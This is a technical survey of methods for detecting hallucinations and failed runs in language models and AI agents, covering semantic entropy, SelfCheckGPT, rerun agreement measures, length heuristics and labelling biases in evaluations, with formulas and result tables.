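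The test is much cheaper where a provider returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly request a single token of output and compare each candidate token's average log probability with its earlier average. Their test can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as existing methods. But frequent testing needs a strict threshold. A developer who checked 200 endpoints every hour would run 4,800 tests a day, and a 1% false-alarm rate per test would produce about 48 false alarms daily.

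A change in the model doesn't always affect the agent's work. For example, one step of fine-tuning may leave every tool call the same. The agent's behaviour can also change when the model hasn't, such as after a small edit to the developer's instructions. After an alarm, the developer still has to rerun the agent on familiar tasks and compare the results.

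## The view that unreliable answers change when the model is asked again

Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question is a warning sign, so rerunning the model can raise an alarm as well as follow one up. If a user asks for the capital of France ten times, the answers will agree, but ten answers about the obscure engraver's birth year will probably differ.

Repeated sampling gives much the same information as token probabilities but needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with models that return no probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't need a reference set either, because each answer is compared with the model's other answers to the same question. However, the settings must let the answers vary, and Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had to set an extra sampling parameter before Gemini 3 Pro produced different runs.

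### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this idea to check long passages. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then generated 20 more versions of each at a temperature of 1. The detector compares every sentence of the original passage with the 20 samples. Its score for sentence *i* is

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

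where $x_i^n$ is 0 if sample *n* supports the sentence and 1 if it does not. A sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75.

In the most accurate version, another language model checks whether each sample supports the sentence. A version that needs less computation uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. The version that needs the least computation counts words and flags a sentence if one of its words rarely appears in the samples. Another version measures the similarity between sentences, and a fifth compares the answers that different samples support for multiple-choice questions about the passage.

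Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 original sentences. The correlation between their ratings of whole passages and the detector's scores was 0.78 with the language model as judge, 0.74 with the NLI model and 0.65 with word counts. The correlation with GPT-3's own average token log probability was only 0.57. Manakul and colleagues also tried using token probabilities from a different model, LLaMA-30B, in place of missing ones, but the best correlation was 0.36.

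The language-model version takes a lot of compute. The passages average eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples requires about 160 judgements per passage, in addition to generating the samples. Fewer samples would often be enough, since the correlation was still 0.76 with four.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Short answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers it to 0.33, which is the semantic entropy, or the entropy over meanings instead of strings.

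Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further in a paper in *Nature*. They sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence. The score is then

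$$SE=-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of group *c*. If the provider withholds token probabilities, a "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group instead. Suppose ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln0.7+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1)=0.80$$

It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

Grouping the answers takes little compute compared with generating them. A small NLI model can do it, comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. In the example, that takes at most 23 comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

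However, mistakes in the grouping directly affect the score. When Llama 2 Chat 70B answered a question about the launch of a television service, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. In the worked example, wrongly splitting the group of seven into groups of four and three would raise the entropy from 0.80 to 1.28.

Semantic entropy also gives each question one score, whichever answer the user received. The score is 0.80 whether that answer belongs to the group of seven or is the one that matches no other. SelfCheckGPT checks the answer the user received, so it would give the unmatched answer a worse score.

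Longer texts need an extra step, because one sample of a biography may discuss the person's family while another discusses their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

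### How the original results have held up

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The average covers five question sets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families. The models answered without source passages, which made errors more common.

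The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The term excludes errors that a model repeats consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception. Any method based on agreement scores such errors as reliable. Agents make these errors too. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), agents repeatedly gave the same wrong answer on 21 of 94 questions.

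A later comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is much less favourable to semantic entropy. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same generated answers for every detector and five extra samples per question for the methods that need them. The table gives AUROC for semantic entropy, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT and perplexity, which needs only the original answer.

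| Model | Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | 0.625 | 0.737 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Questions | 0.660 | 0.698 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3-8B | Questions | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-14B | Questions | 0.587 | 0.629 | 0.672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 0.509 | 0.810 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 0.516 | 0.766 | 0.666 |
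| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.583 | 0.682 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 0.616 | 0.611 | 0.776 |

On question answering, perplexity beat both sampling methods with every model. Villani and colleagues likewise found that sampling ten more answers added little to what the probabilities of a single answer provided. On mathematics, SelfCheckGPT beat perplexity with three of the four models, so extra samples can be worth generating when an answer involves reasoning.

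The grouping step may explain why semantic entropy did so badly on mathematics. The models wrote out their working, and two correct solutions that use different methods may not entail each other, so they could be put in separate groups. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT checks for contradictions instead, and solutions that reach the same number by different methods do not contradict each other. Using five samples instead of ten also makes semantic entropy coarser.

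The lowest AUROCs in the main results may be slightly too high. Many detectors barely beat guessing, so some of the more than 500 AUROCs should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, but none did. The evaluation may have reversed scores that ranked answers the wrong way round.

Li and colleagues also included single tool calls, the task closest to an agent's work. For three of the four models, perplexity beat both versions of SelfCheckGPT they tested. A single call is still much simpler than a run, in which each action affects what the agent sees next.

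### Measuring agreement between runs

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) defines six measures of agreement between whole runs. Each compares an original run, generated at a temperature of 0, with *m* reruns of the same task at 0.7. In the paper's experiments, *m* is 3.

The simplest measure compares closing messages. An NLI model estimates the probability that two messages contradict each other, and the score is one minus the average of that probability over the reruns. This measure is the closest equivalent to comparing short answers, but a closing message is only the agent's report of what it did, so two agents may both write "Your refund is on its way" after refunding different orders.

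Four other measures compare the actions themselves. They record only an action's type, meaning which tool the agent called or whether it wrote to the user. First-action agreement is the share of reruns that begin with the same type of action as the original. Action-set overlap ignores order and repetition:

$$\mathrm{ASC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|S\cap S_j|}{|S\cup S_j|}$$

Here *S* is the set of action types in the original run and $S_j$ is the set in rerun *j*. Suppose the original set is {search, book} and the rerun sets are {search, book}, {search, refund} and {search}. The overlaps are 1, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.61. The second overlap is 1/3 because the two runs share one of three action types.

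Frequency agreement also takes repetition into account. It is one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original run's distribution of action types, *q*, and each rerun's distribution, $q_j$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(q,q_j)=\frac12\sum_v q(v)\log_2\frac{q(v)}{r(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q_j(v)\log_2\frac{q_j(v)}{r(v)}$$

where *r* is the average of the two distributions. The divergence is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action type in common.

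Edit agreement also accounts for order. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from one. The table compares an original run of "search, book" with five possible reruns.

| Rerun | First action | Action set | Frequencies | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
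| search, book | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| search, refund | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| search | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| search, search, search, book | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| book, search | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show a weakness of each measure. Two extra searches halve the edit score even though they are probably harmless. Booking before searching is more worrying, but it doesn't change the set or the frequencies.

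None of the four compares the arguments passed to tools, so two runs that book flights to different cities can agree perfectly. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some support for ignoring arguments. Across 1,140 runs on 19 tasks, with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using the same tools in the same order was associated with success, while variation in the arguments had no significant association with it. That may not hold where one argument decides which order the agent refunds. The τ-bench agent that invented the order number #W0000000 could have called the right tool in every rerun, and none of the four would then have flagged the invented number.

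### Different plans with the same outcome

Comparing actions can also penalize an agent for having several good options. The agent may look up a booking by email address in one run and by phone number in another, then make the same refund in both. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this "intrinsic solution multiplicity" and treats it as an open problem, because high uncertainty at a step may mean either that the agent lacks knowledge or that several actions are valid.

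Bouchard and Chauhan's sixth measure compares the outcomes of repeated runs. A separate language model, gemini-flash-lite, reads the original run and one rerun and judges whether they reached the same result. It is instructed to ignore extra checks, retries and differences in order and, if the agent later reversed a change, to consider only the final effect. For a task with several parts, every part must match. The score is the share of reruns judged equivalent to the original. It measures agreement, so two runs that make the same mistake should count as equivalent.

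To check the judge, Bouchard and Chauhan used 1,365 pairs of airline and retail runs in which at least one run reached the correct database state. When the judge labeled two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs. The check leaves out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database test cannot show whether they failed in the same way. The judge's accuracy on those pairs is therefore unknown, although its verdicts on them determine whether an agent that keeps failing looks reliable.

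In their tests, the judge's verdict and action-set overlap usually ranked highest among the six measures, though neither worked everywhere.

### The cost of running an agent again

Three reruns roughly quadruple the cost of a task. The action measures then need no further model calls, and gemini-flash-lite's verdicts add only about $0.002 per task. According to Mehta, three runs on a question that requires searching several documents cost $0.03 to $0.15, depending on the model. That is affordable for many uses, but the browser games in the tests by Bai and colleagues took around a thousand model calls each, so three reruns would add about 3,000. For this reason, Oh and colleagues consider agreement methods infeasible for long runs.

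A small number of runs also gives a rough estimate. Mehta measures agreement as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If the runs are independent, a standard bound puts the measured share for a given answer within

$$\epsilon_k=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

of its true probability, with probability $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.78 for three runs, which says almost nothing about a number between 0 and 1. It is 0.43 for ten runs and 0.30 for twenty. These are worst-case margins, but there is a further problem with small samples: the most common answer among three runs always has a share of at least a third, even if its true probability is 5%.

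GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same answer in all three runs on only 54% to 62% of Mehta's questions. If only unanimous answers were accepted, people would have to handle around four questions in ten.

For many agents, side effects are a bigger obstacle to repeated runs than money. An agent can safely repeat a search, but it would buy an item twice if it repeated a purchase. Earlier runs can also change what later ones find. If the first run cancels an order, the second finds nothing to cancel and does something else. This difference looks like uncertainty, even if the agent would always make the same choice from the same starting state. Mehta avoids this problem by using tools that only read from a fixed collection of documents, and notes that runs sharing a database would not be independent.

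A developer can give every run its own copy of the database, as τ²-bench does, but few companies have a faithful copy of every system their agents use. Customers are harder to copy, since a real customer is unlikely to have the same conversation four times. Bouchard and Chauhan's reruns regenerate the simulated customer's side of the conversation, so the scores reflect variation in both agent and customer.

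The measures also compare completed runs, so the agent may have done harm before the developer can see that the runs disagree. With a good copy of the environment, the developer could do all the runs there first and carry out the actions in the real environment only if the runs agree.

### Estimating agreement without full reruns

A semantic entropy probe, a small model trained to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer, takes less compute. Once trained, it needs no extra samples, but the developer must have access to the language model's weights. In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.810 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.729 for Qwen3-14B, well above semantic entropy itself. It also did better than semantic entropy for Qwen3-8B, at 0.648, but not for Llama-3.2-3B. A probe can outperform semantic entropy if training averages out the noise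 in entropies computed from only five samples, but the gap between the probe's 0.810 and semantic entropy's 0.625 is surprisingly large.

For agents, a developer could rerun only the first few steps, but whether this works depends on how early the runs diverge. In Mehta's tests, runs by Llama 3.1 70B first diverged at the second step on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In customer service, comparing first actions reveals little because the first action is almost always a message to the user.

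Bouchard and Chauhan also tried sampling the next action without executing it. They sampled five possible next actions at each of 647 decision points in the recorded airline runs of GPT-4o-mini. The score is the share of samples that match what the agent did. Because the check doesn't run tools or need customer replies, it has no side effects and could also be used while the agent is active.

Sampling several actions at each decision point can take more model calls than rerunning the whole task. The runs average 13 decision points, so five samples at each require 65 calls per run, compared with about 39 for three full reruns of the same length. The results were also weak, with an AUROC of at most 0.588 on 50 tasks, of which the agent completed only 12. Because the sampled actions are never carried out, the method cannot show whether a different choice would have changed the outcome or whether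 the agent would have recovered from it.

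## The view that simple confidence heuristics do as well

Counting the words in an answer requires no reference set, access to the model or second run, so a more elaborate detector is worth using only if it performs better. Some barely do, such as the Calibrated Entropy Score, which uses a fitted reference but had a median AUROC only 0.001 above that of perplexity, which needs no reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) warn against over-engineering detectors because they found that answer length can match much more complex methods.

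### Length, step count and stated confidence

The simplest heuristic treats long answers as suspicious. A variant generates several answers to the same question and measures how much their lengths vary. Answers of 5, 6 and 25 tokens have the same average length as answers of 11, 12 and 13, but their standard deviation is 9.2 instead of 0.8. This variant needs as many samples as semantic entropy does, so it saves less computation than one might expect. For agents, the equivalent of answer length is the number of steps in a run.

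Other heuristics use the model's evaluation of its own answer. A developer can get a stated confidence by prompting the model to rate its answer, for instance from 1 to 10, and using the number in the reply. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) instead uses P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true or false. If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.28, P(True) is 0.72, whichever word the model generates.

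P(True) needs token probabilities, so a monitor cannot compute it for GPT-6 Astra. A stated confidence needs only text, but it can be very coarse. Naagarajan and Streif had Mistral-Small-24B rate the chance that each of 660 agent runs had failed, from 0 to 100. It gave 640 of them a rating of 100 and the other 20 a rating of 0, so the ratings cannot be used to decide which of the 640 to review first. When they used the probability of a "yes" instead, the same runs had 642 different scores, but these ranked failures no better than chance. In this test one model rated another's work, but self-ratings can also bunch together.

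### How well models judge their own answers

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested P(True) on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming, using models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples and less so without them, but the examples did little to improve AUROC. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Showing a model several of its other answers first made P(True) more accurate, but generating those answers takes extra compute.

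The results of Villani and colleagues also suggest that P(True) works better on more capable models.

The evidence for stated confidence is weaker. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared self-ratings with five other methods on 600 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, SmolLM2-1.7B and StableLM2-1.6B. On the pooled answers, self-ratings had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by agreement among five samples, at 0.638. When AUROC was averaged over each combination of model and question set, agreement scored higher than self-ratings, at 0.686 against 0.627, but the difference was not significant.

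The self-ratings were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between the score and the observed hallucination rate) of 0.39. The score may not have been a self-rating at all. Cherif defines it as one, but in the results section counts five generations per question and credits "embedding-based similarity", neither of which a self-rating needs.

### Labels that penalise long answers

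To calculate an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used word overlap to decide. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference answer. Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is below 0.3.

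Janiak and colleagues give the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the correct answer. The model replied: "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. The rule therefore labels a correct answer a hallucination. In general, if the correct answer is a single word and the model's answer contains it among *n* words, then

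$$F_1=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

This falls below 0.3 at six words, so the rule rejects every correct answer of six or more words. It also accepts "23 episodes" when the correct answer is "24 episodes", because half the words match.

To see how much these ROUGE labels matter, Janiak and colleagues compared them with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE's. Because the sample favoured answers on which the two methods disagreed, ROUGE is probably more reliable than this on ordinary answers.

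With no examples in the prompt, replacing ROUGE's labels with GPT-4o-mini's lowered 17 of 18 AUROCs across six detectors for Mistral and 11 of 18 for Llama. The largest drop among these detectors was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a fall of 31% from the original AUROC; the paper's figure of 45.9% is a share of the lower number. Length fell further in the same test, from 0.934 to 0.634, so ROUGE had inflated the heuristic's score at least as much as those of the more elaborate methods.

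### Where length does well

The table gives the AUROC with GPT-4o-mini's labels, averaged over the three question sets. "Few-shot" prompts include five questions with short answers, while "zero-shot" prompts include none. Eigenscore uses activations to measure how consistent the samples are.

| Signal | Extra samples | Llama, few-shot | Llama, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
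| Perplexity | 0 | 0.784 | 0.725 | 0.635 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 10 | 0.747 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Length | 0 | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.693 | 0.644 |
| Average length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.645 |
| Variation in length | 10 | 0.751 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.530 |

With few-shot prompts, the length of a single Llama answer had an AUROC of 0.671, well below perplexity at 0.784 and semantic entropy at 0.773. Perplexity also needs no extra samples, so a developer with access to token probabilities would have little reason to choose length for Llama. For Mistral, length beat perplexity and matched Eigenscore, which needs ten extra samples and access to the activations. Each question set has more than 3,600 answers, so the random error in each AUROC is about 0.01 and most of these gaps are real.

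Semantic entropy beat every length measure in all four columns. On individual question sets with few-shot prompts, average length beat semantic entropy only on SQuAD with Mistral and tied with it only on NQ-Open with Llama. The results therefore support using length as a baseline, which some complex detectors fail to beat, but not as a replacement for the best detectors.

Refusals, which Janiak and colleagues count as hallucinations, may explain some of Llama's result. When the examples in the prompt have short answers like "Paris" and "100", a refusal stands out because it is a full sentence. Refusals made up about 27% of Llama's errors on NQ-Open and SQuAD and 8% on TriviaQA, where length was also least accurate. A developer could find refusals with a text search. But refusals cannot explain Mistral's result, because length worked best for that model on TriviaQA, where only about 1% of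 its errors were refusals.

### Why length and error go together

A longer answer makes more claims, and each can be wrong. If every claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing an error. Janiak and colleagues also suggest that a model may add text to keep its answer coherent after inventing something, and that an early error can lead to others.

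*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer answers to GSM8K problems from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were less accurate, probably because harder problems need more working. For news summaries, the relationship between length and quality was weakly positive, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. For translation, it was mostly close to zero, because the length of the source text largely determines the length of the output.

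Many elaborate scores also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a thirty-token answer 0.04. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, is 1.11 for both. But in most of the tests by Vashurin and colleagues, perplexity and mean token entropy still fell as answers became longer.

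A score can be useful even if it correlates with length. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues, Llama's perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 with length but predicted errors much better than length did, so it must contain other information. For Mistral the correlation was −0.42, so even the direction of the correlation depended on the model.

### When the score and the label share a bias

A length effect in the score does more damage when the label has one too. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show why by first working out what happens when labelling errors are random. Let *p* be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *q* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's score, their formula simplifies to

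$$\hat A-0.5=(p+q-1)(A-0.5)$$

where *A* is the true AUROC and $\hat A$ the measured one. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.8, the factor is 0.7, so true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 appear as 0.71 and 0.64. Both detectors look worse than they are, but the better one still comes first.

This protection disappears when the same property affects both the score and the label. Suppose every answer of six or more words is labeled wrong, and the detector uses word count as its score. The detector's AUROC would be 1, although neither the label nor the score depends on whether the answer is correct.

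GPT-4o-mini judged 39.0% of Mistral's zero-shot answers on NQ-Open correct, while ROUGE accepted only 7.8%. If GPT-4o-mini was right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE rejected were correct. Random errors at that rate would have reduced the AUROC of length from 0.634 to 0.59 or less. The AUROC against ROUGE was actually 0.934, so the labelling errors depended on length. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, and the AUROC against ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

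Santilli and colleagues found less support for length than Janiak and colleagues did. They tested eight methods on answers from Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B. Length did well with most labels based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model judged correctness. One likely reason is that the models were told to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". If every answer is one sentence, a longer answer is less likely to be a refusal or a digression.

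A language model is a better judge, but it too can share biases with a detector. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could affect both a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence. They advise checking any judge against human labels, as they did with 450 answers, each labeled by four people.

### How to compare a detector with a heuristic

A fair test compares a detector with the best content-free rule rather than with the chance score of 0.5. Researchers should choose that rule on half of the runs and test it on the other half, because the rule that does best on one sample is partly lucky. In the τ-bench runs by Llama-3.1-8B, step count did better than transcript length, so Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector should be compared with step count.

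The comparison should also show how much of a score remains after accounting for length. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the score *u* from the number of tokens *n*, then keep the difference:

$$u_{\text{adj}}=u-(\alpha n+\beta)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.2. A 60-token answer has an expected score of 0.8, so an actual score of 0.9 leaves a residual of 0.1. A 20-token answer has an expected score of 0.4, so an actual score of 0.6 leaves a residual of 0.2. The short answer now looks more suspicious because its score is further above the expected score for its length.

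This correction overcorrects when long answers are in fact worse. Vashurin and colleagues therefore use some labelled answers to fit a second line, $\hat q(n)$, which predicts quality from length, and subtract its prediction as well. If the expected quality is 0.3 for the 60-token answer and 0.7 for the 20-token one, the adjusted scores become −0.2 and −0.5, and the long answer is again the more suspicious.

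The prediction-rejection ratio measures how much average quality improves when a system rejects its most uncertain answers. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. On GSM8K, the full correction raised the ratio for perplexity by 0.09 on average. Part of that gain may come from $\hat q(n)$, which is itself a length heuristic, so the result also suggests that perplexity combined with length works better than perplexity alone.

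Finally, both methods should score the same runs, and the significance test should be paired. A run that is hard for one method is often hard for the other, so their AUROC estimates tend to be correlated, and the difference between them is more certain than it would be if they were independent. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.04. If the estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.057, and a gap of 0.10 is not significant at the 5% level. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.04, and the gap is significant.

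### The rule that always names the last step

A baseline that ignores the content of a run is most clearly needed when a monitor has to identify the step at which the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always picks the last step. It was right for 67% of failed airline runs by Llama-3.1-70B, 88% of those by Llama-3.1-8B and 96% of failed retail runs by Llama-3.1-8B. Picking the step with the most unusual activations was right in only 31%, 53% and 12% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o, which read the whole run, also did worse than the rule in all three cases.

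The rule works because of how the researchers label omissions. An omission leaves no bad step to find, so their convention is to label the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last one. The language models did poorly partly because they weren't given this convention. When Naagarajan and Streif explained it to Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy on the 8B airline runs rose from 41% to 85%, still slightly below the rule's.

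The rule has no such advantage when the failing step is real. On 38 failures where replaying the run confirmed the decisive step, the best position rule was right 44% of the time, against 43% for a random guess. Random guessing does this well because many of the runs have only a few steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, which more often failed through a harmful action, choosing the last step was right in only 15% of airline runs.

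Naagarajan and Streif therefore report a method's lift, which is its accuracy minus that of the best position rule:

$$L=\mathrm{Acc}(f)-A_{\text{pos}}$$

Mistral-Small-24B's 85% corresponds to a lift of −0.03. Of 30 combinations of method and benchmark, only six had a lift significantly above zero after correction for multiple tests. All six used language models to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a task on which position rules do little better than chance.

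The accuracy a method must beat also depends on how many simple rules the researcher tries. On one part of Who&When, a collection of failed runs by multi-agent systems, the best of the rules "first", "middle" and "last" identified the step that caused the failure in 14% of held-out runs. Always naming the second step was right 26% of the time, slightly more often than the best method in the paper that introduced the collection. A later system, RAFFLES, reached 52%, so methods that use the content of the run can clearly beat rules based on position on this task.

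### Heuristics that change direction

The main objection to length and step count is that what they indicate depends on the task. On τ-bench, transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but only 0.456 on retail tasks. A rule that flags long runs would therefore help on airline tasks but do slightly worse than chance on retail tasks, even with the same model as the agent. Reversing the rule for retail tasks would raise its AUROC only to 0.544. Step count was more stable, but it also lost most of its predictive value on retail tasks.

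More elaborate scores can have the same problem. In Cherif's tests, semantic entropy was one of three methods whose scores tended to be higher for correct answers than for hallucinations. Cherif reversed these scores before reporting the results, which was possible only because the answers were labeled. The tests used small models and only 600 answers, so the result may not apply to larger models, but it shows that a score can run in the opposite direction from the one predicted by theory.

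A developer therefore needs some labelled runs from the agent's own task, though possibly only a few dozen, before relying on a heuristic, which removes part of the heuristic's advantage over a reference set. With 20 successes and 20 failures, an AUROC of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the developer could usually tell that long airline runs are suspicious. The same number of retail runs would show that length is not a strong signal there, but not whether longer runs are slightly more or slightly less likely to fail.

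## Whether an unusual output is a wrong one

Length, token entropy, distance from a reference set and disagreement between answers are all proxies for correctness. Each can reveal an error only if the error changes its value. The table uses a customer service agent to give an example of each combination of usual or unusual and right or wrong outputs.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The agent books the flight that the customer described | The agent books the right route on a date that the customer never gave |
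| Unusual | The agent splits a refund between two cards because the customer paid with both | The agent repeats the same search 20 times |

An anomaly detector classifies the ordinary booking and the repeated search correctly, but it raises a false alarm over the split refund and misses the invented date. The false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, but adding a few similar cases to the reference set may prevent the next one, as 20 Swahili examples did for the monitor by Feng and colleagues. The invented date is harder to catch, because any threshold low enough to flag it also flags the ordinary bookings it resembles.

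The share of errors that look usual limits how good a detector can be. AUROC is an average over failures. If a share *w* of the failures score just like successes, the detector can only guess on those, and

$$A=(1-w)A_u+0.5\,w$$

where $A_u$ is its AUROC on the failures that look unusual. With $A_u$ at 0.95 and *w* at 0.4, the overall AUROC is 0.77. Even a perfect score on the unusual failures would raise it only to 0.80.

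### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model that lacks a fact is often uncertain, and token probabilities or repeated sampling can reveal that uncertainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a case that is harder to detect, in which a model can give the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one.

The researchers first tested what each model knew. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave exactly that answer six times, once when always choosing the most probable token and five times with random sampling. They then asked the question again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob were taking a hard test that they only needed to pass. If a model knew the answer but answered wrongly after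 the introduction, the researchers classed the error as a hallucination despite knowledge.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones:

$$T^*=\arg\min_t\Big(\#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty}>t\}+\#\{\text{correct answers with certainty}<t\}\Big)$$

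Wrong answers above $T^*$ counted as confident errors. The two groups were the same size, which made the test stricter. If the groups had kept their natural proportions, in which errors are rare, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as confident.

Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the threshold when Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with and without instruction tuning, answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Gemma-2-27B did no better than Gemma-2-9B. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In one test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's had a probability of at least 0.9.

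These percentages are miss rates at the best threshold, and any imperfect signal misses some errors. The same confident errors also recur, which is better evidence that they are a distinct group. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the errors that were confident under either of the two introductions were confident under both. The same measure of overlap was 8% for random groups of errors of the same size and 14% for the model's least certain errors. The contrast was much weaker for the base model, with an overlap of 28% for the confident errors and 23% for the least certain ones.

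Some of the "errors" also look correct. Of the paper's six examples, one marks "species richness" as a wrong name for the number of species in an area, though that is the standard term. Another marks Molly Parker as wrong for the mother in *Lost in Space*, though she played that role in the 2018 remake. High confidence in such answers is reasonable, so marking them wrong inflates the share of confident errors.

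A second study by the same group, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts, including plain requests for help and instructions to answer accurately without speculating. Across all the study's prompts, the base models gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions they knew and 7% to 14% of the Natural Questions ones. With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of such errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. For the base Mistral model, confident errors work out at slightly under 1% of known TriviaQA questions and nearly 4% of known Natural Questions ones.

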